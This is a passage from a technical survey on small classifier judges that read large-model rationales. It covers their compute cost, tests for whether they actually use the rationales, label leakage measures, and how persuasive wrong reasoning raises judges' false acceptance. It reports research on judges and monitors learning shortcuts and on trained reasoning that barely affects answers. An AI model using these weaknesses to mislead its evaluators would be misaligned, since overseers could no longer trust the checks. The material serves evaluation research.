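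The readout helped most on benchmarks where the length of an answer predicts the label. On LLMBar's adversarial set, whose creators made the worse answer look better, part of the gain may be a learned preference for short answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by removing the influence of length and eight other surface features. This lowered the readout's average score across 50 judges from 75.8% to 61.0%, still well above the 50.0% it scored with shuffled labels. On benchmarks where length barely predicts the label, the readout was hardly better than averaging the judge's own verdicts over both orders of the answers.

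The frozen model may not need to be very large. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the last layer of a chatbot to flag harmful prompts and responses. With Gemma 2 as the chatbot, the average F1 for responses was 83.6 at 2 billion parameters, 84.3 at 9 billion and 84.6 at 27 billion. Model family mattered more than size, with Llama 3.1 reaching only 79.7 at 8 billion parameters and 81.6 at 70 billion.

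A readout is attractive for judging rationales because the large model may already have done most of the computation needed. ExplainHM and CRAVE have a large model read both rationales but keep only its preliminary verdict. A readout could use the activations from the same pass with almost no extra computation, and might replace the small judge altogether. The developer would need access to the large model's activations, which rules out most commercial services, and would also need to compare the readout with a fine-tuned small judge on the same rationales.

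### What a smaller judge saves

When a large model writes new rationales for every item, the judge accounts for very little of the computation. A standard estimate is

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues count only the tokens that a model generates. Here the count must include the tokens it reads as well, because reading is nearly all that the small judge does. The example below uses ExplainHM's model sizes and length limits, with these assumptions:

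- The generator has 13 billion parameters.
- The item and the instructions take up 350 tokens, including the image.
- Each of the two rationales is 256 tokens long.
- For the preliminary verdict, the generator reads the item, the instructions and both rationales, which come to 862 tokens, and writes two more.
- The judge reads 512 tokens.

The generator then processes 2 × (350 + 256) + 864 = 2,076 tokens per item, which takes about 54 trillion operations. The judge takes 0.08 trillion operations with Flan-T5-small, 0.26 trillion with Flan-T5-base and 0.80 trillion with Flan-T5-large. Replacing the large judge with the small one would cut the total by 1.3%.

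The difference in waiting time is even greater, because a model has to write its tokens one after another but can read many at once. Xuan and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 48 milliseconds to write one token. At that speed, a 256-token rationale takes about 12 seconds. Jeon and colleagues' encoders took 16 and 20 milliseconds to classify one exchange. The hardware may differ, but that could not plausibly explain a difference of several hundredfold.

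Jeon and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. With the token counts above, using it to write the rationales and verdicts for a million items would cost $4,132. At the highest speeds that Jeon and colleagues measured, on a machine that rents for $22.03 an hour, a million items would cost $25 with the 150-million-parameter encoder and $60 with the 400-million-parameter one. Longer inputs would raise both encoder costs.

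The saving from a smaller judge matters only when the generator does less work. The table shows the total cost per million items under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | 150-million judge | 400-million judge | Saved by the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rationales for every item | $4,157 | $4,192 | 0.8% |
| Stored rationales for half of the items | $2,091 | $2,126 | 1.7% |
| Rationales only for the 23% of items that are least certain | $981 | $1,025 | 4% |
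| No rationales, after distillation | $25 | $60 | 59% |

Storing rationales helps when items recur, as popular memes do. It also helps during development, because a team can write the rationales once and use them to train judges of every size.

The 23% in the third row comes from Hu and colleagues' mixed system, in which a judge without rationales passed on only its least certain items. The saving depends on that judge being unsure about the items it would get wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a similar scheme, in which a simple text-matching program checked each answer and used EuroBERT only when it couldn't find a final answer in the text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, far short of the 97.7% EuroBERT reached when it checked everything. The program often found an answer but misjudged it, and those cases never reached EuroBERT. A judge that is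 confident when it is wrong would cause the same problem.

Distillation saves the most, and it is the one arrangement in the table where the judge's size should weigh heavily in the budget.

These figures apply to judges with fewer than a billion parameters. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, processed 1.3 exchanges a second on the same machine, which works out to about $4,700 per million exchanges. A judge of that size would more than double the cost of the full system.

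### Finding the right size

Because the results vary so much between tasks, a developer has to find the right size by experiment. The following procedure keeps the cost down:

1. Write and store the rationales for all labelled items. Set aside one part of the data for choosing the size and another for the final test.
2. Start with the smallest judge that can read the item and both rationales without cutting them short. Train it with several random seeds, then do the same with two or three larger judges. Search for a good learning rate at each size.
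3. Plot accuracy against size on the held-out data, showing the spread between seeds. If two judges disagree on 20% of items, a two-point difference only just reaches significance with about 1,900 items, so a test set of 350 memes can't settle the choice.
4. Repeat the training with half of the labelled data. If the larger judges fall further behind with less data, collecting more labels may make them worthwhile.
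5. Plot accuracy against size again on items with misleading rationales, where the argument for the wrong label is the more convincing one.

The last step is necessary because accuracy on ordinary items doesn't measure resistance to a persuasive mistake. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part of LLMBar. On the adversarial part, their mean accuracy was 45.6%, even with results averaged over both answer orders, and 72% of them did worse than chance. These judges compared answers rather than rationales and had no training on the task, but a fine-tuned judge could have the same weakness without its developer noticing.

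Items on which the preliminary verdict was wrong make a convenient first test set, because each already comes with an argument for the wrong label that a large model preferred. If larger judges are more accurate on these items but not on ordinary ones, the extra size is probably worth paying for. In the example above, moving from 150 to 400 million parameters adds $35 per million items.

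## Testing whether the judge reads the rationales

A small judge can label items accurately without using the arguments it receives. It has at least three ways to do so:

- It can classify the item alone. A judge might have learned that claims beginning "No point on the Earth's surface" tend to be false, because sweeping claims often are, and ignore what the rationales say about Everest and Chimborazo.
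- It can recognise the typical form of a rationale. Once the wording shows which label a text defends, the judge can work out from the item whether that label fits.
- It can pick up a label that the rationales give away, for instance if the generator sounds confident only when it defends the right answer.

Retraining the judge without rationales doesn't rule these out. If accuracy drops, the rationales were useful, but the useful part may have been the generator's tone. A judge that relies on tone could fail as soon as the generator changes, and the rationale it returns to users would have little to do with its verdict.

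### Why form alone can be enough

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE so that they could test for this problem. As in e-SNLI, the label for a pair of sentences is entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters, each on human explanations for one label. They then tried three arrangements for the RoBERTa-base judge:

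- Independent: the judge reads the sentences with one rationale at a time and gives that rationale's label a single score.
- Aggregate: the judge again reads one rationale at a time but gives two scores, V1 for evidence in favour of the rationale's label and V2 for evidence against it. Evidence against entailment counts towards contradiction, and the reverse. If the entailment rationale claims that a dog is a cat, that is a reason to choose contradiction.
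- Append: the judge reads the sentences and all three rationales as one text and scores the labels together.

The Aggregate scores combine as follows:

score(entailment) = ln(exp V1(entailment rationale) + exp V2(contradiction rationale))

score(contradiction) = ln(exp V1(contradiction rationale) + exp V2(entailment rationale))

score(neutral) = V1(neutral rationale)

In the Independent arrangement, only the rationales distinguish the three inputs, but the judge can still find the right label by using each rationale only to identify which label it supports. This is possible because people explain different labels in different ways. An entailment explanation might say that a guitar is an instrument, and a contradiction explanation that a man cannot sleep and play the guitar at the same time. If the judge recognises the "cannot do both" form, it can check for itself whether the sentences contradict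 each other and give a high score if they do. It can treat the other two rationales in the same way. The right label then wins, and it would have won with any other contradiction rationale in place of the real one.

### Deletion and shuffling

Kumar and Talukdar tested for this shortcut by changing the judge's input after training. They also trained some judges with extra examples meant to prevent it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the development set of SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs they used.

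| Arrangement | Extra training | Full input | Sentences only | Rationales only | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Aggregate | No | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Append | No | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Independent | Yes | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Aggregate | Yes | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

Deleting the rationales cut the Independent judge's accuracy to 33.8%, about what it would get by always giving the same label. This drop was inevitable because, without rationales, the judge gets the same input for all three labels and has to score them equally. It would happen however the judge had used the texts before, so it isn't evidence that the judge depended on the arguments. The judge with extra training also fell to 33.8%, so deletion doesn't distinguish between the two judges.

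Shuffling the rationales can show whether a judge reads them. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each rationale with a random one written for a different pair of sentences but for the same label. A judge that relied on the arguments should have failed, because they no longer matched the sentences. The Independent judge fell only from 91.6% to 88.1% without the extra training, but from 91.3% to 35.3% with it.

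Deletion was informative for the Append judge, which stayed at 91.2% without the rationales and so hardly needed them. The judges in ExplainHM and CRAVE could also ignore the rationales, because their designs don't force equal scores for all labels when the rationales are missing. Developers should run both tests on systems like these.

Kumar and Talukdar warn against concluding from the rationales-only column that the judge without extra training relied more on the rationales, even though it scored higher there (69.4% against 46.1%). Their other results support this warning. An Independent judge that they trained on rationales alone reached 84.1% on SNLI's test set, so the rationales contain much of the information needed. When a judge that has always had the sentences loses them, the test partly measures how it copes with unfamiliar input.

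### Training on mismatched rationales

The extra training uses mismatched rationales as negative examples. For a pair of sentences labelled "entailment", Kumar and Talukdar draw entailment rationales at random from other pairs and train the judge to score the pair's own rationale higher. All of these rationales have the same form, so the judge can't identify the right one by form alone.

The fall to 35.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shuffling test uses the same kind of mismatch as the training. A judge could pass by using the old shortcut and also checking that the rationale mentions the same people and things as the sentences. It would then reject a rationale about a dog when the sentences describe a guitarist, without following any argument. Kumar and Talukdar accept that their method leaves room for other shortcuts, and they see NILE's main advantage as making them easy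 to test for.

The training lowered the Independent judge's accuracy on SNLI's test set by only 0.2 points. The drop was larger on MNLI, which contains sentence pairs from other kinds of text and which Kumar and Talukdar did not use for training. The Independent judge fell from 74.8% to 72.9% on one MNLI development set and from 75.2% to 73.0% on the other, and the Aggregate judge fell by about three points. A RoBERTa-base classifier that used no rationales reached 79.3% on both sets.

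Depending more on the rationales came with lower accuracy on unfamiliar material. A likely reason is that the GPT-2 generators were also worse there. Human raters accepted an average of 82 of the Independent judge's 100 explanations on SNLI, but only 46 on MNLI. A developer who only wants accurate labels may therefore prefer a judge that can fall back on the item. The extra training makes more sense if users will see the chosen rationale as the reason for the verdict.

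The method suits judges that score each rationale separately. A judge that reads all the rationales together has no separate score to lower when they don't match the item. If the developer trained it to give the true label even with mismatched rationales, it would learn to ignore them. Training it to give equal probability to each label would be more sensible.

### Label leakage

A rationale leaks its label if its wording reveals the label without the reader having to follow the argument. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes LAS, a measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, adjusted for this leakage. The observer is a T5-base model that predicts the answer from the item and the explanation together, from the item alone and from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues randomly remove the item or the explanation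 during training so that the observer has seen all three kinds of input.

If the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain on an item is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The measure averages the gain within each group and then gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

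The table shows an invented test with 100 items.

| Group | Items | Right from the item alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +35 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | +26 points |

LAS is ½ (35 − 10) = 12.5 points, less than half the overall gain. The explanations that didn't leak made the observer slightly worse.

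The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On a set of common-sense questions, one model answered each question and then explained its answer. The observer predicted the answers 92.3% of the time with these explanations and 90.1% of the time with human ones. But LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. A model that wrote an explanation for every possible answer, much like NILE, scored 10.3.

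Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on e-SNLI. Their definition can't distinguish a text that merely states the answer from a good argument with an obvious conclusion. Weighting leaking and non-leaking explanations equally is also a problem when nearly all of them leak. On e-SNLI, the 3% of human explanations that don't leak determine half of the score.

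A T5 model is also an imperfect stand-in for a human reader. Three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 examples and agreed with T5 about leakage in 468 of them. Most of the disagreements were over leaks that T5 had missed.

Per-label rationales can state their labels without revealing which one is correct, but the pair still leaks the answer if something other than the arguments shows which text is right. For example, if the generator writes "clearly" for correct labels and "may" for incorrect ones, a judge could score well using those two words alone. A developer who checked only for stated labels would miss this leak.

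### Measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, ask how much a rationale adds to a sentence that merely combines the item with its label. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, that sentence would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It supports the answer but gives no reason for it. They train one T5-large model to predict the label from this restatement and another to predict it from the restatement and the rationale:

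REV = ln P(label | restatement, rationale) − ln P(label | restatement)

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, REV is 0.41. A rationale that adds nothing scores about zero, and one that points to a different label scores below zero. REV can be positive for a wrong label if the rationale supports it with new information. The argument that Everest is the farthest point might score well, for example, because it adds a height and a ranking. Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy for this reason.

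Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out another weakness. The restatement already contains the answer, so a model may be almost certain of the label before it gets the rationale, which leaves very little to measure. Their own method removes the influence of leaking words instead:

1. A very simple text classifier learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words that influence it most count as possible leaks.
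2. A T5 model rewrites those words, once for each label, and leaves the rest of the rationale as it was.
3. Another T5 model trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever changes between them.

The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the true label compared with a model that sees only the item. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with relevant facts written by people.

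| Measure | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Adding the answer to the facts should hardly change the score, and only RORA met that condition. Without its three steps, the score rose to 0.673, close to 0.693, the difference between a coin flip and certainty. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of its groups is then empty. Jiang and colleagues also found that RORA ranked rationales from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5-large in the same order as human raters did.

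RORA would probably miss a leak that comes from the tone of a whole paragraph, because its first step looks for individual words. All of these measures also assess the rationales rather than the judge, and a particular judge can ignore even a very informative rationale.

### Necessary and sufficient rationales

More recent work changes the reasoning and measures how a model's answer responds. In their study of misinformation detectors, Wang, Miao and colleagues removed one step of a rationale at a time:

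contribution of a step = ln P(verdict | claim, full rationale) − ln P(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

Two large Qwen3 models generated the rationales, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B supplied the probabilities. Even when the verdict was correct, about 43% of the steps had a negative contribution, and most contributions were close to zero. Removing one step at a time can understate a step's value. If two steps make the same point, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both might have a larger one.

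They also looked for the smallest set of steps that would support the verdict about as well as the full rationale. Two steps were enough for 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer for 12.9%. These figures may be low partly because the formula, as printed, requires the shortened rationale to make the model slightly more confident than the full one did.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied models that write reasoning before they answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how much the probability of the final answer differed from its probability with the full reasoning. The average difference is near zero if the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

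To test sufficiency, they deleted explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match. This standard is lenient because two identical wrong answers would also pass.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for correct final answers. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 tasks, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, the model improved about as much when trained to answer without reasoning. Training first on a few good examples, or adding rewards for influence and sufficiency, reduced the problem.

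Judges that read rationales also train on correct labels alone, so the same thing could happen to them. A developer could cut both rationales short at several points and record the judge's answer each time. If the answer stops changing after the first few words, the judge is probably relying on the item or on how the rationales begin.

A judge can also neglect the item. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score solutions to a problem so that a system can pick the best one. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose among 16 solutions to each of a large set of maths problems. Its choices were right 66.5% of the time when it saw the problem and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without selection.

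Replacing the problem with a different one, or altering its numbers, affected the scores more than removing it did. The model could evidently detect when the problem and solution didn't match, but it hardly needed the problem when they did, perhaps partly because a worked solution repeats most of the problem. Rationales often repeat the claim too, so a judge that does well without seeing the item isn't necessarily relying on a leak.

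### Judges that learned where the reasoning stops

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a small judge learning the wrong thing. Its judges read the record of an AI agent's failed run and name the step where it went wrong. They read generated reasoning and learn from labels alone, though the reasoning isn't a rationale for each label.

The main test uses 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. Each run has 30 steps. Who&When Pro, the benchmark that includes these runs, caused each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one run, the agent decides that a CD will do instead of a cellphone. In another, it says "the book has been accounted for" although it has not found the book.

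Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B to name the faulty step, training each model twice with different random seeds. They tested the judges on tasks held out from training. They then left the error unchanged, had DeepSeek V4 Pro write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after it, and tested the judges again. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Original record | Reasoning continued |
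|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Word-based classifier | 100.0 | 91.0 |

The fine-tuned judges found 310 or 311 of the 311 errors, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the agent's reasoning continued past the error. In the original records, the reasoning stopped at the error in all but one run, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators inserted the errors. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, would have found 310 errors.

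A deletion test would have been misleading here too. Without any reasoning in the record, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell to between 8% and 16%, which would also happen if they had been checking the reasoning for mistakes.

Several controls indicate that the judges depended on where the reasoning ended. When Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step after the error, the four fine-tuned judges lost between 1 and 59 points. For the two judges they tested further, adding the same sentence before the error caused no loss, and neither did rewording the reasoning at the error. The added text also can't explain most of the loss, because the word-based classifier, which scores each step separately and can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points.

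When Xu and Gao made step 30 the last step with reasoning, at most 26 of 310 answers moved there, so the judges had not simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning. The smaller model mostly switched to step 29, while the larger one's new answers were typically around step 25. Checking only for answers at step 30 would have missed the problem, so a developer should also check whether accuracy falls.

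The 8-billion-parameter judges had learned something else useful, since even with continued reasoning they were 9 and 14 points more accurate than GPT-4.1. They may have picked up the wording of the faulty steps, because the word-based classifier found every error in the original records from words like "already" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether those words reflect a real mistake, such as declaring a task finished too early, or are traces of the inserted instruction.

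The experiment covers one agent, one way of creating errors and two model sizes, so it doesn't establish that larger judges are generally safer. It does suggest checking for similar traces in systems where a judge reads rationales. A generator that has to defend a wrong label may write a shorter text or use vague wording, such as the "seems to be" that LLaVA used when it couldn't argue for a disputed label, and training on labels alone rewards a judge for using such traces.

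### A suite of tests

The first two tests below show which shortcuts are available. The other four show whether the judge depends on them.

1. Item only. Train a separate judge without rationales. If it matches the full judge, the rationales aren't raising accuracy, though they may still change individual answers. Count the items that only one of the two judges gets right. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier each located 82 of 163 errors but had only 36 of them in common.
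2. Rationales only. Remove the label words and train a separate judge on the rationales without the item. High accuracy may mean that true labels get better arguments, which is what the design relies on, or that the rationales leak. Train a simple word-counting classifier as well. It can't follow an argument, so if it does nearly as well, the wording is probably giving the answer away.
3. Shuffled. Replace both rationales with those of another item, keeping each one matched to its label. If accuracy barely changes, the judge is using the item or the form of the texts. If it falls, the judge depends on something specific to the rationales, which may still be only their tone.
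4. Swapped order. Exchange the two rationales. Unless their order conveys the preliminary verdict, the answer should stay the same. If the system passes the verdict separately, reverse it and leave the texts alone. The share of answers that change shows how much the judge relies on the hint.
5. Paraphrased. Have another model reword the rationales without changing their claims. A large drop points to reliance on particular phrases. A small one doesn't clear the judge, because paraphrasing may leave a clue in place. The word-based classifier in the audit still found 273 of 285 errors after DeepSeek V4 Pro had reworded them.
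6. New generator. Test the judge on rationales from a different model, then retrain it on those rationales and test it again. The difference between the two scores is the cost of outdated training. If accuracy stays low even after retraining, the new rationales are probably harder to judge.

The third test is more useful with a second version that borrows the rationales from an item with the same true label. If the generator sounds more confident when it argues for the true label, that difference still indicates the right answer, even though the arguments are about a different item. The table shows the expected results for judges that rely on different cues.

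| What the judge relies on | Rationales from a random item | Rationales from an item with the same true label |
|---|---|---|
| The item, or the form of the rationales | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| The generator's tone | Accuracy falls to about chance | Accuracy stays high |
| What the rationales say about the item | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The fourth test closely resembles tests of models that compare two answers. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures how often swapping labels such as "human" and "LLM" between the answers changes the verdict, and records whether the judge mentions the label in its explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changes only the cues around the texts, and reports that cues about length and confidence shifted judgments of identical summaries.

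*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison in the sixth test must include retraining. Judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters were trained to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Every judge trained on solutions from weaker models did worse on solutions from stronger ones. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions always helped, by up to 7.6 points, so some of the drop came from outdated training, though some may have come from stronger models making subtler mistakes. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems absent from their training data, which is a reason to use new items in this test.

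A judge that passes all six tests is sensitive to what the rationales say, but its reasoning about them may still be unsound. Suppose it wrongly accepts a rationale and labels the Everest claim "true" because 8,849 metres is the larger height. Its answer could still change when the rationales come from another item and stay the same when they are swapped or reworded, as the tests require.

To test more directly whether the judge follows the reasoning, a developer could change one word in the rationale for "false", so that it places sea level at the equator 21 kilometres "nearer" to the Earth's centre than at the poles. The topic, tone and length stay the same, but the argument about Chimborazo no longer works. If the judge remains just as confident in "false", it either could already answer without the rationale or wasn't following the argument.

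## Measuring over-trust in persuasive rationales

Even a judge that reads its rationales closely can be misled by them. ExplainHM's small judge accepted the potato-farmer meme as a harmless family joke, although its input also contained the correct argument. LLaVA's rationale for "harmful" had identified the mockery of disabled people and mentioned Down syndrome.

The judge again wrongly chose "harmless" for a meme that shows a woman with a caption calling her a "sandwich maker" that "doubles as an ironing board". LLaVA's rationale for "harmless" described a woman enjoying a sandwich while getting some ironing done. Its rationale for "harmful" was little better, because it described the meme as being about domestic violence and missed the insult to women.

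In both cases, a fluent rationale for the wrong label won. But Lin and colleagues don't report how the judge would have labelled these memes without rationales, so the rationales may not have caused the errors. To find out, a developer has to judge the same items with and without the rationale:

false acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

over-trust = false acceptance rate with the rationale − false acceptance rate without it

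If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers without a rationale and 35% with one, its over-trust is 15 percentage points. The developer also needs the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, because a judge can accept fewer wrong answers by rejecting more answers overall.

### Ten judges, with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran this comparison on ten prompted judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A generator wrote step-by-step reasoning and a short answer to each question. Each judge assessed the answer both with and without seeing the reasoning. It had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection could mean either that the judge thought the answer was wrong or that it was unsure.

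The generators were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions covers single facts, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers itself, its agreement with the truth fell from 58.2% to 33.2% once it saw the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, seeing the reasoning raised agreement from 75.8% to 84.0%.

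The paper also reports each judge's "overconfidence", which it defines as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. However, the figures in its tables are shares of all answers. Dividing them by 76.8%, the share of answers that were wrong, gives the false acceptance rate. This rate rose from 50% (38.2/76.8) to 86% (65.8/76.8) for Qwen3-8B and fell from 29% (22.0/76.8) to 8% (5.8/76.8) for Claude. The table gives the converted rates for all ten judges, in per cent.

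| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with reasoning | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 81 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 80 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 92 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
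| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak showed over-trust. Their acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 6 to 38 points when they were shown the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rise was small partly because it already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers without reasoning. After seeing the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted about 170 wrong answers that it had previously rejected. Claude accepted only three such answers, and it rejected 83 wrong answers that it had previously accepted.

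The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In another experiment on Natural Questions, where 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, its false acceptance rate as a judge rose only from 42% to 49%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 68% to 52%. Tu and colleagues don't explain why the two experiments differ, so a rise of 36 points may not be typical of small judges.

Small judges do much better when they can compare an answer with the correct one. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 prompted judges the correct answer along with a student model's reasoning. The best judge with fewer than 5 billion parameters was 88.2% accurate. The tasks differ from those of Tu and colleagues, but the result suggests that lack of knowledge is a large part of the problem. A judge labelling a new meme or claim has no correct answer to consult.

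### Why agreement can hide over-trust

A judge's agreement with the truth depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on its two error rates:

agreement = a (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − a)(1 − false acceptance rate)

where a is the share of answers that are right. If most answers are right, a judge can raise its agreement by accepting more of everything.

On GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a program that accepted every answer would have reached 94.0% agreement. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also raised its false acceptance rate from 40% to 87%, or from 12 to 26 of the 30 wrong answers. The higher rate was similar to its rate on Natural Questions.

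MATH500 shows the same effect within a single dataset. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 85.0% to 86.6% when it was given the reasoning. On a subset with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

The mix of right and wrong answers also makes Claude's result on Natural Questions look better than it is. Most answers there were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have given 76.8% agreement. Claude rejected 9% of the right answers without the reasoning and 44% with it. If the set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers and Claude's error rates stayed the same, its agreement would be 81% without the reasoning and 74% with it.

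DeepSeek-V3.1 made this opposite error even more often on HotpotQA. Its false rejection rate rose from 38% to 68% when it saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning. A likely cause is that flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer, which a judge may reject when it finds the flaw.

### Fluency, facts and position

Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to find out what the judges responded to. They disrupted its flow by inserting four true but irrelevant general-knowledge sentences, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made some of the facts false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. They placed the sentences at either the start or the end of the reasoning.

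The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge accepted. The questions came from a selected part of Natural Questions, on which 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right.

| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | Mostly false sentences at start | Mostly false sentences at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
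| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Adding true but irrelevant sentences at the start lowered acceptance for every judge, by 4 to 30 points. Adding them at the end had less effect. Making the sentences false lowered acceptance further for the three Qwen3 judges, but not consistently for the others.

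Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges, but their evidence on fluency is stronger. The false facts were unrelated to the questions, so a judge could react to them without being able to check the argument for the answer. A judge that accepts fewer answers isn't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers in one version, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones.

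### Reasoning from a stronger generator

The strong judges' resistance largely disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. On Natural Questions, 46.4% of its answers were correct. The table shows the false acceptance rates (%) of the six judges that Tu and colleagues tested on these answers.

| Judge | Answer only | With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 91 |
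| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 63 |

GPT-4o's over-trust was 70 points for reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, 6 or 7 points for reasoning from the two larger Qwen3 models, and zero for reasoning from Qwen3-8B. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong. The generators also gave different answers, so the differences in over-trust may not be due only to the quality of the reasoning. But each judge saw the same DeepSeek answers with and without the reasoning, and the rise when the reasoning was included is far too large to be chance.

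This supports the concern that a better generator can make a judge less safe, even if it writes fewer wrong answers of its own.

### Readier to accept, or worse at telling right from wrong

Over-trust can arise in two ways. A rationale may make the judge readier to accept any answer, or it may make the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these effects with two measures from signal detection theory:

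sensitivity = z(1 − false acceptance rate) − z(false rejection rate)

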